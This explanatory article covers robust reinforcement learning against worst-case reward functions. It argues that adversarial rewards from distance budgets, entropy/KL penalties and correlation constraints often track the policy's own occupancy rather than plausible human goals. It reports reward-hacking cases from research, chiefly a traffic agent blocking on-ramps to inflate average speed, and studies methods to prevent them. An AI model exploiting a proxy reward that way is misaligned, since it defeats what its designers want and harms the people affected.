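# Worst-case rewards in robust reinforcement learning: why they can be implausible, and how structure makes them readable

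## Training an agent against the worst reward it might face

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function scores each action, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Robust reinforcement learning allows for mistakes in the description of the task. Most of this work deals with mistakes about how the world responds to the agent, but a smaller line of work deals with mistakes in the reward function. The designer specifies a set of reward functions, any of which might be the right one, and trains the agent to do as well as it can under the least favourable of them. This training produces both a policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and a worst-case reward function that the designer did not write by hand. Even if the policy is good, that reward function may not mean anything to a person who looks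 at it.

### Policies, returns and occupancy

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on *s* and *a*. A reward function *R* assigns a number to every state-action pair. The agent follows a policy π, which gives each available action a probability in each state. If the agent drives a few automated cars in traffic, the state might be the position and speed of every car on a stretch of road, and the action might be the acceleration of the automated cars.

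A policy left to run produces an endless stream of rewards. The discounted return reduces the stream to one number by giving a reward *t* steps ahead the weight γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1:

$$J(\pi,R) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to one, so the return is a weighted average of the rewards at each step, with earlier steps counting for more.

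There is a second way to write the return, and nearly everything about adversarial rewards follows from it. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, derives it in a few lines. The expected reward at step *t* is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the probability that the agent is at that pair at step *t* times the reward there. Put this into the return, swap the order of the two sums, and collect everything that multiplies a given *R*(*s*,*a*). With the 1 − γ scaling, the multiplier is

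$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a)$$

This is the occupancy measure of the policy, the discounted share of time that it spends on each state-action pair. The return is then occupancy times reward, summed over pairs:

$$J(\pi,R)=\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

In a small example from the same notes, an agent starts in a neutral state, moves to either a good state or a bad one, returns to the neutral state, and repeats this forever. The reward is 1 in the good state and 0 in the others. Suppose γ is 1/2 and the policy always reaches the good state. The weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and the agent is in the good state on every second step, so its occupancy there is 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3. The return is also 1/3. A policy that reaches the good state only half the time has a return of 1/6.

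If the reward in the bad state changes from 0 to −1,000, the first policy still earns 1/3 because it spends no time there, while the second drops to about −166. Changing a state's reward affects what a policy earns in proportion to the time the policy spends in that state, so an adversary can do damage only by changing rewards in states the policy visits.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Designers can seldom write down what they want in a form that a program can maximise, so they train the agent on a proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward that would express what they want. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that people who write a proxy by hand usually have ordinary behaviour in mind and pick something that tracks the goal under that behaviour. In their traffic example, automated cars on a simulated highway help to regulate a larger flow of human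 drivers. The true reward is the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary driving.

An agent that maximised average speed learned to park automated cars across the on-ramps. Traffic already on the highway then moved freely and the average rose, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. On the true reward, measured in thousands, a policy that imitated human driving scored −2.28 and the policy trained on speed scored −57.38. Training directly on the true reward, which is possible only in a simulation, gave −0.93.

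This is reward hacking, and Laidlaw and colleagues define it by comparison with a reference policy, one whose behaviour is known and acceptable (here, the model of human driving). Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does:

$$J(\pi,R_{\text{true}}) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R_{\text{true}})$$

The reference policy sets a threshold so that a mediocre result does not count as hacking. It also determines which rewards can count as proxies. An agent that maximised the negative of the true reward would do terrible things, but it would not be exploiting a good proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require the proxy to correlate with the true reward on the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. On other pairs, the two rewards may differ by any amount. For example, human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on an on-ramp,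 so the link between speed and commute time could fail there without anyone having seen it fail.

### The max-min problem

If the proxy is unreliable, one response is to stop treating it as the only candidate. The designer sets up an uncertainty set 𝒰, a collection of reward functions that is supposed to contain the true one, and looks for the policy whose return is highest under the worst member:

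$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{R\in\mathcal{U}}\;J(\pi,R)$$

*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a zero-sum game in which the agent picks a policy and an adversary picks the reward. The adversary is the minimising half of the computation, and the reward it returns for a given policy is that policy's worst-case reward. Most uncertainty sets in this literature consist of every reward within some distance of a base reward, usually the proxy.

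Grand-Clément gives a very small example with one state and two actions. Under one candidate reward, the first action has reward 1 and the second has reward 0, and under the other candidate these values are swapped. A policy that plays the first action with probability *x* has a return of *x* under one candidate and 1 − *x* under the other, so its worst-case return is the smaller of the two. This is highest at *x* = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. A policy that always plays the same action has a worst-case return of 0.

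The example also shows that the worst reward in a set depends on the policy, and that a modest change in the policy can reverse it. At *x* = 0.6 the adversary picks the candidate that rewards the second action, at *x* = 0.4 it picks the opposite one, and at *x* = 1/2 the two tie. This dependence is easy to forget when reading worst-case rewards in larger problems.

An agent that could observe its true reward would do better than 1/2 here, because it could try an action once, learn which candidate reward was true, and act on that from then on. The basic max-min problem rules this out, since the policy depends on states and actions but not on observed rewards. That assumption seems right for reward hacking, where the agent does not observe the true reward.

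The difficulty of the problem depends on the set of rewards. For a fixed policy, the return is linear in the reward, so the adversary only has to minimize a linear function over the set. When the set is a short list of candidates and the model of the world is small and known, the whole problem becomes a linear program over occupancies, which maximizes a lower bound on the return that holds for every listed reward. In larger problems, a training program typically repeats three steps: estimating where the current policy spends its time, finding the worst reward for that policy, and adjusting the policy.

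### What the worst case is good for

Solving the problem guarantees that the policy's true return is no lower than its worst-case return, provided the true reward is in the set. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, point out that the reward can be uncertain even when everything else about a task is well understood, for instance when a designer fits it to a limited set of labelled examples or to human preferences. They imagine a self-driving car that heads for the wrong destination because its training ignored this uncertainty, and another that never approaches its destination because the set gives the adversary so much freedom. A larger set is more likely to contain the true reward, but the return it guarantees is lower.

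Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply the max-min problem to reward hacking. Their set of candidate rewards contains every reward that has an assumed correlation with the proxy on the reference policy's data. They scale the candidates so that each gives the reference policy a return of zero. A policy with a worst-case return above zero would therefore beat the reference policy under every candidate. If the true reward is among the candidates, such a policy could not be a case of reward hacking, provided that it keeps to state-action pairs that the reference policy also visits.

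In practice the guarantee was much weaker than that. In the traffic experiment, the max-min policy earned a true reward of about −750, compared with about −1,004 for the reference policy, so the training seems to have helped. But its worst-case return was about −268, in units of the reward's standard deviation under the reference policy, which was far too low to prove an improvement.

If the policy's average is −268, the adversary's reward must assign −268 or lower to at least one state-action pair that the policy visits, even though this reward varies by about one unit over ordinary driving. A crash might deserve such a low value, but it is less clear that anything the trained cars were doing deserved it.

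Training uses the adversary's reward only as a signal, so the guarantee doesn't require anyone to look at it. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest that the reward can also serve as a diagnostic tool by showing which parts of the proxy a policy could exploit. A designer could then revise the proxy or decide where to ask people for better feedback. Suppose the adversary responded to the on-ramp policy with a reward that heavily penalised stationary cars on ramps. A traffic engineer would see at once that average speed leaves out waiting time, and would know what to add. This seems to be an advantage over methods that only hold the agent close to the reference policy, which produce a safer policy but don't show the designer what might have gone wrong.

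A worst-case reward helps a designer diagnose problems with a proxy only if someone could plausibly hold that reward. Changing the proxy in response to a reward no one could hold would not guard against any real risk. These rewards do harm even if no one reads them, because the agent gives up performance under plausible rewards to guard against implausible ones.

### Implausible, uninterpretable, or both

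Liu, Sun and Zheng acknowledge that when the uncertainty set is broad, the learned worst-case rewards "may themselves be implausible or uninterpretable". To address both problems, they admit only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed or commute time.

"Learned" covers several things here. In Liu, Sun and Zheng's main method, the adversary's reward comes from a formula, and the only part learned in the ordinary sense is a neural network that estimates how the policy's occupancy compares with the reference policy's. In their version with features, the adversary's reward is a short list of weights that the algorithm solves for. The reward could also be a neural network trained in alternation with the policy, but they leave that case to future work because the adversary's problem may then have no closed-form solution. Someone inspecting the reward would face a number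 for every state-action pair in the first case, a handful of weights in the second, and possibly millions of parameters in the third.

The two complaints are also different. A reward is plausible if someone who knows the task could accept it as a possible statement of the task's purpose. It is interpretable if a reader can correctly say what behaviour it favours and what it penalises.

A reward can easily be both readable and absurd. For example, "one point for every minute that a driver spends in traffic" is a clear reward function with one feature and one weight, but no traffic authority wants it. Restricting an adversary to named features therefore does not by itself prevent absurd rewards.

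A reward can also be plausible but unreadable. Developers commonly train language models against a reward model, a neural network fitted to human judgements of which answers are better. This network may capture much of what people want, but nobody can tell its purpose from its parameters. *reward-lens* (2026), which introduces a software library for examining the internals of reward models, describes tests of their behaviour as a mature industry and study of their mechanisms as almost non-existent.

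The word "correctly" in the definition of interpretability matters because a reader can find a reward clear and still misunderstand it. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes earlier experiments that tested understanding by asking people to predict an agent's actions or to pick the best course of action under its reward. Explanations that look reasonable can still fail such tests. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a network's output, to learned rewards. They found that the rewards often relied on accidental features of the environment, and that existing interpretability techniques often responded to irrelevant changes in the reward.

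A reward function can be made easier to interpret without becoming more plausible. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, convert a reward function into a simpler but equivalent one before displaying it, and report that the simpler version is often much easier to understand. If the original was implausible, the simpler one is too, but a reader has a better chance of noticing.

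## What the adversary does when rewards may move a fixed distance

The simplest kind of uncertainty set lets the adversary move the proxy reward by a limited amount in any direction. The designer only has to guess how large the mistakes in the proxy could be, not which ones are likely. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, extend reward robustness to a wider class of objectives and still treat a ball around the training objective as a natural choice. For such sets, a few lines of algebra give the worst-case reward, which depends mostly on the distance measure used to define the set.

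### A separate budget for each state-action pair

Suppose the designer gives each state-action pair its own budget α(*s*,*a*), so that the reward there can end up anywhere between *R*₀(*s*,*a*) − α(*s*,*a*) and *R*₀(*s*,*a*) + α(*s*,*a*), where *R*₀ is the proxy. Researchers call this a rectangular set, because what the adversary does at one pair places no limit on what it does at another. Occupancies are never negative, so the adversary does the most damage by lowering every reward as far as it can:

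$$R_{\text{worst}}(s,a)=R_0(s,a)-\alpha(s,a)$$

The policy does not appear in this formula, so training against this adversary is ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward that the designer could have written down beforehand. At pairs that the policy never visits, the choice of reward does not affect the policy's return, so making the full cut there is only a convention.

If all the budgets are equal, robust training does not change which policies are optimal. Occupancies add up to one, so the adversary lowers every policy's return by exactly α. The general rule, given in Grand-Clément's notes, is that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. An agent that learned to park on the on-ramps to raise average speed would still park there, with a lower guaranteed return.

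Unequal budgets do change behaviour, because the agent avoids state-action pairs with large budgets. That is sensible if the designer knows where the proxy is unreliable, but the worst-case reward then only reflects the designer's doubts. If it heavily penalises stopping on a ramp, that is because someone gave that pair a large budget.

In an intermediate case, each state has one budget that its actions share. If distance is Euclidean, the adversary lowers the reward most for the action the policy chooses most often. A policy that always picks the same action loses the whole budget α in each state it visits, while one that chooses evenly among four actions loses half of it. This gives the agent a reason to randomise within each state, but no reason to spread its time across states.

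### One budget for the whole reward function

Gadot and colleagues give the adversary a single budget for everything. They treat the reward function as one long list of numbers and admit every list within distance α of the proxy, so a large change at one pair leaves less for the others. Their distance is an *L*ₚ norm: raise the size of each change to the power *p*, add up the results, and take the *p*-th root. Euclidean distance is the case *p* = 2. For *p* greater than 1, they prove that the worst-case reward is

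$$R_{\text{worst}}(s,a)=R_0(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\lVert\mu_\pi\rVert_q}\right)^{q-1},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

and that the worst-case return is

$$J(\pi,R_{\text{worst}})=J(\pi,R_0)-\alpha\,\lVert\mu_\pi\rVert_q$$

The Euclidean case shows where this comes from. Write Δ(*s*,*a*) for the change the adversary makes at each pair. It wants the sum of μ(*s*,*a*)Δ(*s*,*a*) to be as low as possible, while the squares of the changes add up to at most α². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum can't go below −α‖μ‖₂, and it reaches that value only when the list of changes points directly against the list of occupancies:

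$$\Delta(s,a)=-\alpha\,\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\lVert\mu_\pi\rVert_2}$$

The adversary lowers each reward in proportion to the time the policy spends on that state-action pair. Suppose there are four pairs, the adversary can move the rewards a Euclidean distance of 1, and the policy spends 70% of its time on the first pair and 10% on each of the others. The adversary cuts the first reward by about 0.97 and the others by about 0.14 each. The policy's return falls by about 0.72, which is the Euclidean length of the list of time fractions, √0.52. A policy that spent a quarter of its time on each pair would lose only 0.5. The table compares this limit on the adversary with two others.

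| Limit on the adversary, with a budget of 1 | Changes to the four rewards (occupancies 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | Loss of return | Loss if occupancies were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budget for each pair | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared budget, Euclidean distance | −0.97, −0.14, −0.14, −0.14 | 0.72 | 0.5 |
| Shared budget, sum of absolute changes | −1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.7 | 0.25 |

In the last row (*p* = 1), the adversary puts its whole budget on the most visited pair. As *p* goes to infinity, the shared budget becomes an equal, separate budget for each pair, and the adversary again cuts every reward by the same amount.

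With a shared budget, the agent can protect itself by spreading its time over more state-action pairs. Gadot and colleagues call this frequency regularisation. Regularisation adds a penalty to the training objective, in this case for visiting a few pairs too often.

The formula does not depend on what the pairs are. If the policy parks cars on the on-ramps, the Euclidean adversary would penalise stationary cars on ramps, because the automated cars spend most of their time there. A traffic engineer could easily mistake this for a discovery about the proxy. But if the cars spent most of their time cruising at a sensible speed, the adversary would penalise that, and just as heavily if their time was equally concentrated.

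### What agents gain when the budget is shared

Gadot and colleagues wanted to make robust agents less conservative. Planning algorithms for robust problems usually look for the worst case one state at a time. Gadot and colleagues prove that, on a set where states share a budget, such an algorithm in effect solves the problem for the smallest set that contains the original and gives each state its own budget. For a Euclidean budget of α, this larger set gives every state the full α. With 15 states, the adversary could then move the reward function √15 times as far, or almost four times.

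The state-by-state method is popular because robust problems with uncertain transitions can be very hard to solve without it. Grand-Clément's notes explain that uncertain rewards are easier because the return is linear in the reward, so the problem is manageable with a convex set of rewards even without separate budgets. Gadot and colleagues give a gradient method for shared budgets and prove that it converges to the best robust policy.

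The researchers compared per-state and shared budgets on small random problems with 5, 10 or 15 states and five actions. They trained one policy against a Euclidean budget of α in each state, and another against a single budget of α for the whole reward function. They then drew 1,000 test rewards from a normal distribution centred on the training reward, with errors correlated across state-action pairs, and averaged each policy's return over the worst 5% of them. The shared-budget policy did better, and its results were more stable as α changed. The stability may matter more in practice, since a designer rarely knows the right α. Part of the gap between the policies arose because separate budgets gave the per-state adversary more freedom, making it much stronger at any one value of α.

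The researchers also trained agents on two standard simulated control tasks, adding a penalty to each. In one, a car has to get out of a valley and is penalised for pressing the accelerator too gently. In the other, a four-legged robot has to walk forward and is penalised for staying within a strip around the centre line. They fixed the threshold for each penalty at 1 during training, then varied it in testing from 0 to 2 for the car and from 0 to 4 for the robot. When the threshold was far from its training value, the shared-budget agents did better than a standard algorithm. These agents also did better than agents trained on a variety of thresholds, which seems impressive because the latter had already trained on this kind of change.

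These experiments are evidence that shared budgets produce better policies. They provide little evidence about the adversary's rewards, because the test rewards were random draws or penalties that the researchers designed. Gadot and colleagues argue that a shared budget is more interpretable because one can think of its single radius as an attacker's budget. That seems right about the size of the set, but the reward that the adversary picks from the set is still the proxy minus a record of where the policy went.

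### The adversary inside entropy and KL penalties

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train against an adversary of this sort even though nobody added one. A common technique gives the agent a bonus for entropy, which measures how random its choices are. A related technique charges the agent for departing from a default policy π₀, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the actions the agent takes. The training objective becomes

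$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi,R_0)-\frac1\beta\sum_{s}\mu_\pi(s)\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}$$

where μ_π(*s*) is the share of time spent in state *s*, and a small β means a strong penalty. If π₀ chooses uniformly among the actions, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus lead to the same best policy.

In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) prove a general link between penalties and adversaries. Their theorem covers any training objective that is a concave function of the occupancy measure, which includes ordinary return minus a convex penalty. The highest value of such an objective equals the lowest value an adversary can reach by choosing a reward to minimise the sum of two terms: the best return any policy could get under that reward, and a penalty on the adversary for choosing it. The penalty in the agent's objective determines the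 adversary's penalty. For entropy, the adversary's penalty grows exponentially with the size of a cut to the reward, so large cuts are allowed but soon stop being worthwhile.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turn this price into an explicit set. Let *c*(*s*,*a*) be the amount by which the adversary cuts a reward, with negative values for increases. Under a KL penalty, the cuts in every state have to satisfy

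$$\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid s)\,e^{\beta c(s,a)}\le 1$$

and the worst choice against a given policy is

$$c(s,a)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}$$

Suppose β is 1, the default policy chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and the trained policy uses 0.9 and 0.1. The adversary lowers the first action's reward by log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, and raises the second's by 1.61. This lowers the trained policy's expected reward by 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37, which is the KL divergence between the two policies.

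The adversary raises one reward because the constraint would not otherwise let it cut the other. With no changes, the left-hand side is already 1, so any cut has to be offset by an increase. The adversary raises the reward of the action that the policy seldom takes, where the increase does the policy little good, and this lets it cut the reward of the action the policy takes nine times in ten. The 1.61 is therefore a way to make the 0.59 possible, not evidence that the designer could have a strong hidden preference for the second action.

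The amounts also depend on β, a training setting. With the same two policies and a β of 0.1, the cut would be 5.9 and the increase 16.1. With a β of 10, they would be 0.06 and 0.16.

Brekelmans and colleagues plotted these changes for a small grid world, in which an agent earns 5 points for picking up a pill, loses 1 point for stepping in water, and earns nothing otherwise. They trained policies with different penalty strengths and coloured each move by how much the adversary changed its reward. In the square just to the left of the goal, the adversary cut the reward for moving right, towards the goal, and raised the reward for moving up or down, towards the water. This pattern arises only because the agent goes right in that square more often than a random policy would. Read as a guess about the task, it would suggest that the designer might want the agent to step in water.

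### Rewards under which every policy is equally good

More strangely, at the end of training the adversary's changes remove the agent's reason to prefer either of the two actions. Suppose the proxy gives 2.20 for the first action and 0 for the second. With β at 1 and the same default, the best regularised policy chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The adversary lowers the first reward and raises the second, both to 1.61.

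Brekelmans and colleagues show that this happens in every state once the policy is optimal for the penalised objective. At each state-action pair, the adversary cuts the reward by the action's advantage, which is how much the action's expected long-run return exceeds the value of the state. Game theorists call this an indifference condition. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who mixes all three moves does so because each has the same expected payoff.

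Husain and colleagues reach the same place from the other direction. They show that, for entropy and many similar penalties, the final worst-case reward has the form

$$R_{\text{worst}}(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

where *V* assigns a number to each state and *s*′ is the next state. (The same form matters later for deciding when two reward functions ask for the same behaviour.) If an agent collects this reward at every step, the discounted term it loses at one step cancels the term it gains at the next, and only the value of the starting state remains. Every policy therefore earns exactly the same return.

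Another of their theorems establishes that the regularised policy is optimal for the adversary's reward. With an entropy penalty, this is no reassurance about the policy, because every other policy is also optimal for that reward, including one that spends all its time in the water. By the definition of interpretability used here, a reader could correctly say only that the reward favours no policy over another.

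If training stops early, the adversary's reward does favour some actions over others, but this is a result of the unfinished training. In a one-step problem with a KL penalty, the reward is highest for the actions that the current policy uses too little compared with the best regularised policy, so it reflects what the agent has yet to learn about the penalised proxy.

Entropy can still help the policy, even when the adversary's reward function would be useless to a reader. Husain and colleagues trained agents to swing up a pendulum after adding about 5 points to every reward of −5 or below, then tested them on the original reward. Some entropy gave better results than none, but too much made the results worse. They saw the same pattern with a simulated running robot.

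### What Eysenbach and Levine add

In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine study the plain entropy bonus, with no default policy. They stress that the set of allowed rewards depends on the policy, so the adversary can make larger changes where the agent goes. With an entropy weight of 1, their worst-case reward is *R*₀(*s*,*a*) − log π(*a*|*s*).

One of their examples has a single decision between two actions with rewards of 2 and 1. The best policy under the entropy bonus picks the first action about 73% of the time. Putting those probabilities into the formula gives a reward of 2.31 for each action, so the supposedly worst reward is higher than the original for both. With a finite list of actions, the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so subtracting it can never lower a reward.

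Brekelmans and colleagues object that nobody wants robustness to reward increases. To fix this, they measure entropy relative to a uniform default policy. In the same example, this lowers both worst-case rewards by log 2, to 1.62, so the adversary now cuts the first reward and raises the second. The best policy is the same either way. Whether the adversary seems to punish or reward the agent therefore depends on a constant that has no effect on behaviour, which is a good reason not to infer much from the level of a worst-case reward.

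Eysenbach and Levine also tested the claim about rewards directly, on four simulated control tasks. Agents trained with and without entropy both earned high ordinary returns, but only those trained with entropy did well under the worst-case reward. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average of the worst-case reward, *R*₀ − log π, is the ordinary reward plus the entropy, which is what those agents were trained to maximise.

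More surprisingly, they prove that an entropy bonus can also protect an agent against altered transitions, provided that it trains on a more pessimistic version of the reward, which uses the logarithm of the original and adds a term for how unpredictable the next state is. In one experiment, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in the way. The arm trained without the bonus always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the arm trained with it had learned many routes, some of which still worked. In another task, the arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the worst place to move the hole. When they moved it by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the arm trained with the bonus still succeeded.

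The proof represents a change in the world as a change in the reward. So even when an adversary's reward corresponds to a real danger, the danger may be something, such as an obstacle on the table, that has nothing to do with what the designer wants.

### Reading the changes as a map of exposure

The changes in this section depend on budgets, penalty strengths, default policies and the agent's own behaviour. If a policy visits two state-action pairs equally often, an adversary with a shared budget would make the same cuts even if their labels were swapped, so that "waiting on the ramp" became "driving at the speed limit". A person who sincerely held such a reward would have to want the agent to do less of whatever it happens to do most. These rewards reflect what the policy does, so it would be a mistake to treat them as hypotheses about what people want.

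The adversary's choices can still be useful to know. An error of a given size in the proxy reduces return most where the policy spends the most time, and a shared-budget adversary identifies exactly those places. A designer with time to check only a few parts of the proxy could reasonably start there. But counting the agent's visits would give the same list, and neither method gives any evidence that the proxy is wrong in those places.

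One way to use such evidence is to count changes at some pairs more heavily toward the distance limit. Gadot and colleagues extend their theorem to these weighted distances, but warn that the weight must be positive everywhere the policy goes. At a pair with zero weight, the adversary can lower the reward without limit, so any policy that goes there has a worst-case return of minus infinity. If the adversary's reward is limited only by its correlation with the proxy on the reference policy's data, the weight is zero wherever the reference policy never goes.

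## An adversary limited only by correlation with the proxy

A designer who bounds the distance between the proxy and the true reward has to specify the proxy's largest possible error. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this error often has no limit in realistic cases of reward hacking. They instead assume that the two rewards are correlated under the reference policy. This assumption is weaker and easier to believe, but an adversary constrained only by it can choose some very strange rewards.

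### Correlated proxies

Rewards come in arbitrary units, so the first step is to put them on a common scale. For each reward function, subtract its average under the reference policy and divide by its standard deviation there. Write *P* for the proxy on this scale and *R* for a candidate true reward. The proxy is *r*-correlated with *R* if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[P\,R]=r,\qquad r>0$$

where the average runs over state-action pairs in proportion to the time the reference policy spends on them.

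The definition also covers proxies learned from data. Suppose people judge a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and a developer fits a reward model to their judgements. If the model is accurate on new behaviour of the same kind, its scores will correlate with what the people wanted.

On the common scale, the correlation between *P* and *R* determines the distance between them. Their average squared difference is 2 − 2*r*, so every candidate with a correlation of 0.5 is at a distance of exactly 1 from the proxy. The average weights each pair by the reference policy's occupancy, so pairs that the reference policy never visits don't count.

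### ORPO

Laidlaw and colleagues use the assumption to bound how badly a policy can do. Let *m* be the policy's average of *P*, and let *L* be the density ratio, which is the policy's occupancy of a pair divided by the reference policy's. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of *L* over the policy's own time, minus one. It is zero if the two policies have the same occupancies, and it grows quickly if the policy spends time where the reference policy seldom goes. For any policy that keeps to pairs the reference policy visits, they prove that

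$$\frac{J(\pi,R_{\text{true}})-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R_{\text{true}})}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\;\ge\;\frac1r\Big(m-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

where σ_true is the standard deviation of the true reward under the reference policy. Their training method, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), maximises the bracket on the right. The agent earns proxy reward and pays a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the penalty is larger when the assumed correlation is lower.

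Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but it compares action probabilities using the KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare occupancies using the χ² divergence. They compare occupancies because a small change in actions can lead to very different states. In a simulation of a diabetic patient, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, but took the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range. They also prove that, within a very broad family of penalties based only on action probabilities, none can guarantee an improvement in true reward. They prefer χ² to KL because KL grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio. A pair that the policy visits 1,000 times as often as the reference policy does contributes 1,000 to the average used to compute χ², but only about 7 to the corresponding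 average for KL.

In their traffic experiment, the best version of ORPO scored −1.15 thousand on the true reward, about half the reference policy's loss. It also beat the reference policy in the four other environments they tried. However, they chose the penalty strength using the true reward, which a designer could not do in practice.

### Solving for the worst reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng keep the correlation assumption but look for the worst candidate directly. Their method, Max-Min, trains the policy against that candidate.

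The solution is easiest to see by splitting each candidate in two. Any reward with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation *r* with the proxy has the form

$$R=rP+\sqrt{1-r^2}\;U$$

where *U* also has mean 0 and variance 1, and has no correlation with *P*. The first term is the same for every candidate, so choosing *U* is the adversary's only decision.

The policy's return is the average of *R* over the policy's time. This equals the average of *L* × *R* over the reference policy's time, because multiplying by the density ratio *L* converts the reference policy's occupancies into the policy's. The return is therefore *rm* plus √(1 − *r*²) times the reference average of *L* × *U*, and the adversary makes that average as negative as possible.

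Ideally it would set *U* to a large negative multiple of *L*, but *U* must have mean 0 and no correlation with the proxy. The adversary therefore removes the parts of *L* that it cannot use. The mean of *L* under the reference policy is 1, and its covariance with *P* is *m*, which leaves *L* − 1 − *mP*. A statistician would recognise this as the residual from a regression of the density ratio on the proxy. Its variance is χ² − *m*², so dividing by the square root of that and reversing the sign gives the best *U*. The worst-case reward is

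$$R^*=rP-\sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{L-1-mP}{\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}}$$

and the worst-case return is

$$J(\pi,R^*)=r\,m-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}$$

The adversary shrinks the proxy and subtracts whatever part of the density ratio the proxy does not explain. Liu, Sun and Zheng derive this with Lagrange multipliers. Rewards with variance exactly 1 form the surface of a sphere, which is not a convex set, so they also have to show that the result is the true minimum. It is, because a linear function on a sphere has one minimum, one maximum and no other stationary points.

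ORPO's penalty trains the agent on a reward close to the adversary's *R*\*. To apply the penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues give the agent the proxy minus a multiple of the density ratio. This reward differs from *R*\* mainly in that it keeps the part of the density ratio explained by the proxy.

The two guarantees are also closer than they look. Max-Min's worst-case return is an exact minimum, so it is never below ORPO's bound and is usually higher. But a little algebra shows that both are positive under the same condition:

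$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}>\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The left-hand side is the correlation between the proxy and the density ratio under the reference policy. When *r* is 0.5, it must exceed 0.87. To guarantee improvement, a policy must therefore shift its time towards high-proxy pairs almost in proportion to their proxy reward. ORPO can certify any policy that Max-Min can. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any *r* between 0 and 1, there are problems where no policy has a positive bound, even though some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards.

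### A robot with four ways to make a trip

Suppose a delivery robot makes each trip slowly or fast, along a clear route or near people. Each trip is a single decision with no later consequences, so occupancies are shares of trips. Human operators supply the reference policy. They nearly always take the clear route, and they drive fast near people on 1% of trips. The proxy is speed, and a policy trained on it drives fast near people on 40% of trips. Let *r* be 0.5.

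| Option | Reference share | Policy share | Proxy *P* | Density ratio *L* | Ratio predicted from proxy, 1 + *mP* | Worst-case reward *R*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, clear | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.92 | 0.11 | 0.09 | −0.47 |
| Fast, clear | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.08 | 1.22 | 2.07 | 0.73 |
| Slow, near people | 0.09 | 0 | −0.92 | 0 | 0.09 | −0.44 |
| Fast, near people | 0.01 | 0.40 | 1.08 | 40 | 2.07 | −8.02 |

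The policy's average of *P* is 0.98 and χ² is 15.7, so the worst-case return is 0.5 × 0.98 − 0.87 × 3.84, or −2.83. ORPO's bound for the same policy is −4.89.

The last column looks excellent at first. The adversary seems to have heavily penalised the one thing a sensible person would worry about. Fast driving on the clear route still gets a positive reward.

Suppose that the second feature of the route is the colour of the floor, so that "near people" becomes "on blue tiles". The operators rarely drive fast on blue tiles, for no particular reason, but the trained policy often does. The numbers in the table stay the same, so the worst-case reward for driving fast on blue tiles is −8.02, a penalty that nobody could want.

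Swapping the labels "clear" and "near people" gives an even worse result. The operators now work in a crowded building and spend most of their time near people, while the trained policy drives fast along an empty corridor. The adversary assigns a reward of −8.02 to fast driving where it is safest.

The formula contains only the proxy, the two policies' occupancies and *r*, so *R*\* carries no information about harm beyond what the operators' habits reflect. The adversary will penalise a policy for doing something the operators avoid because it is dangerous, but it will penalise a policy just as heavily for doing something they avoid by accident.

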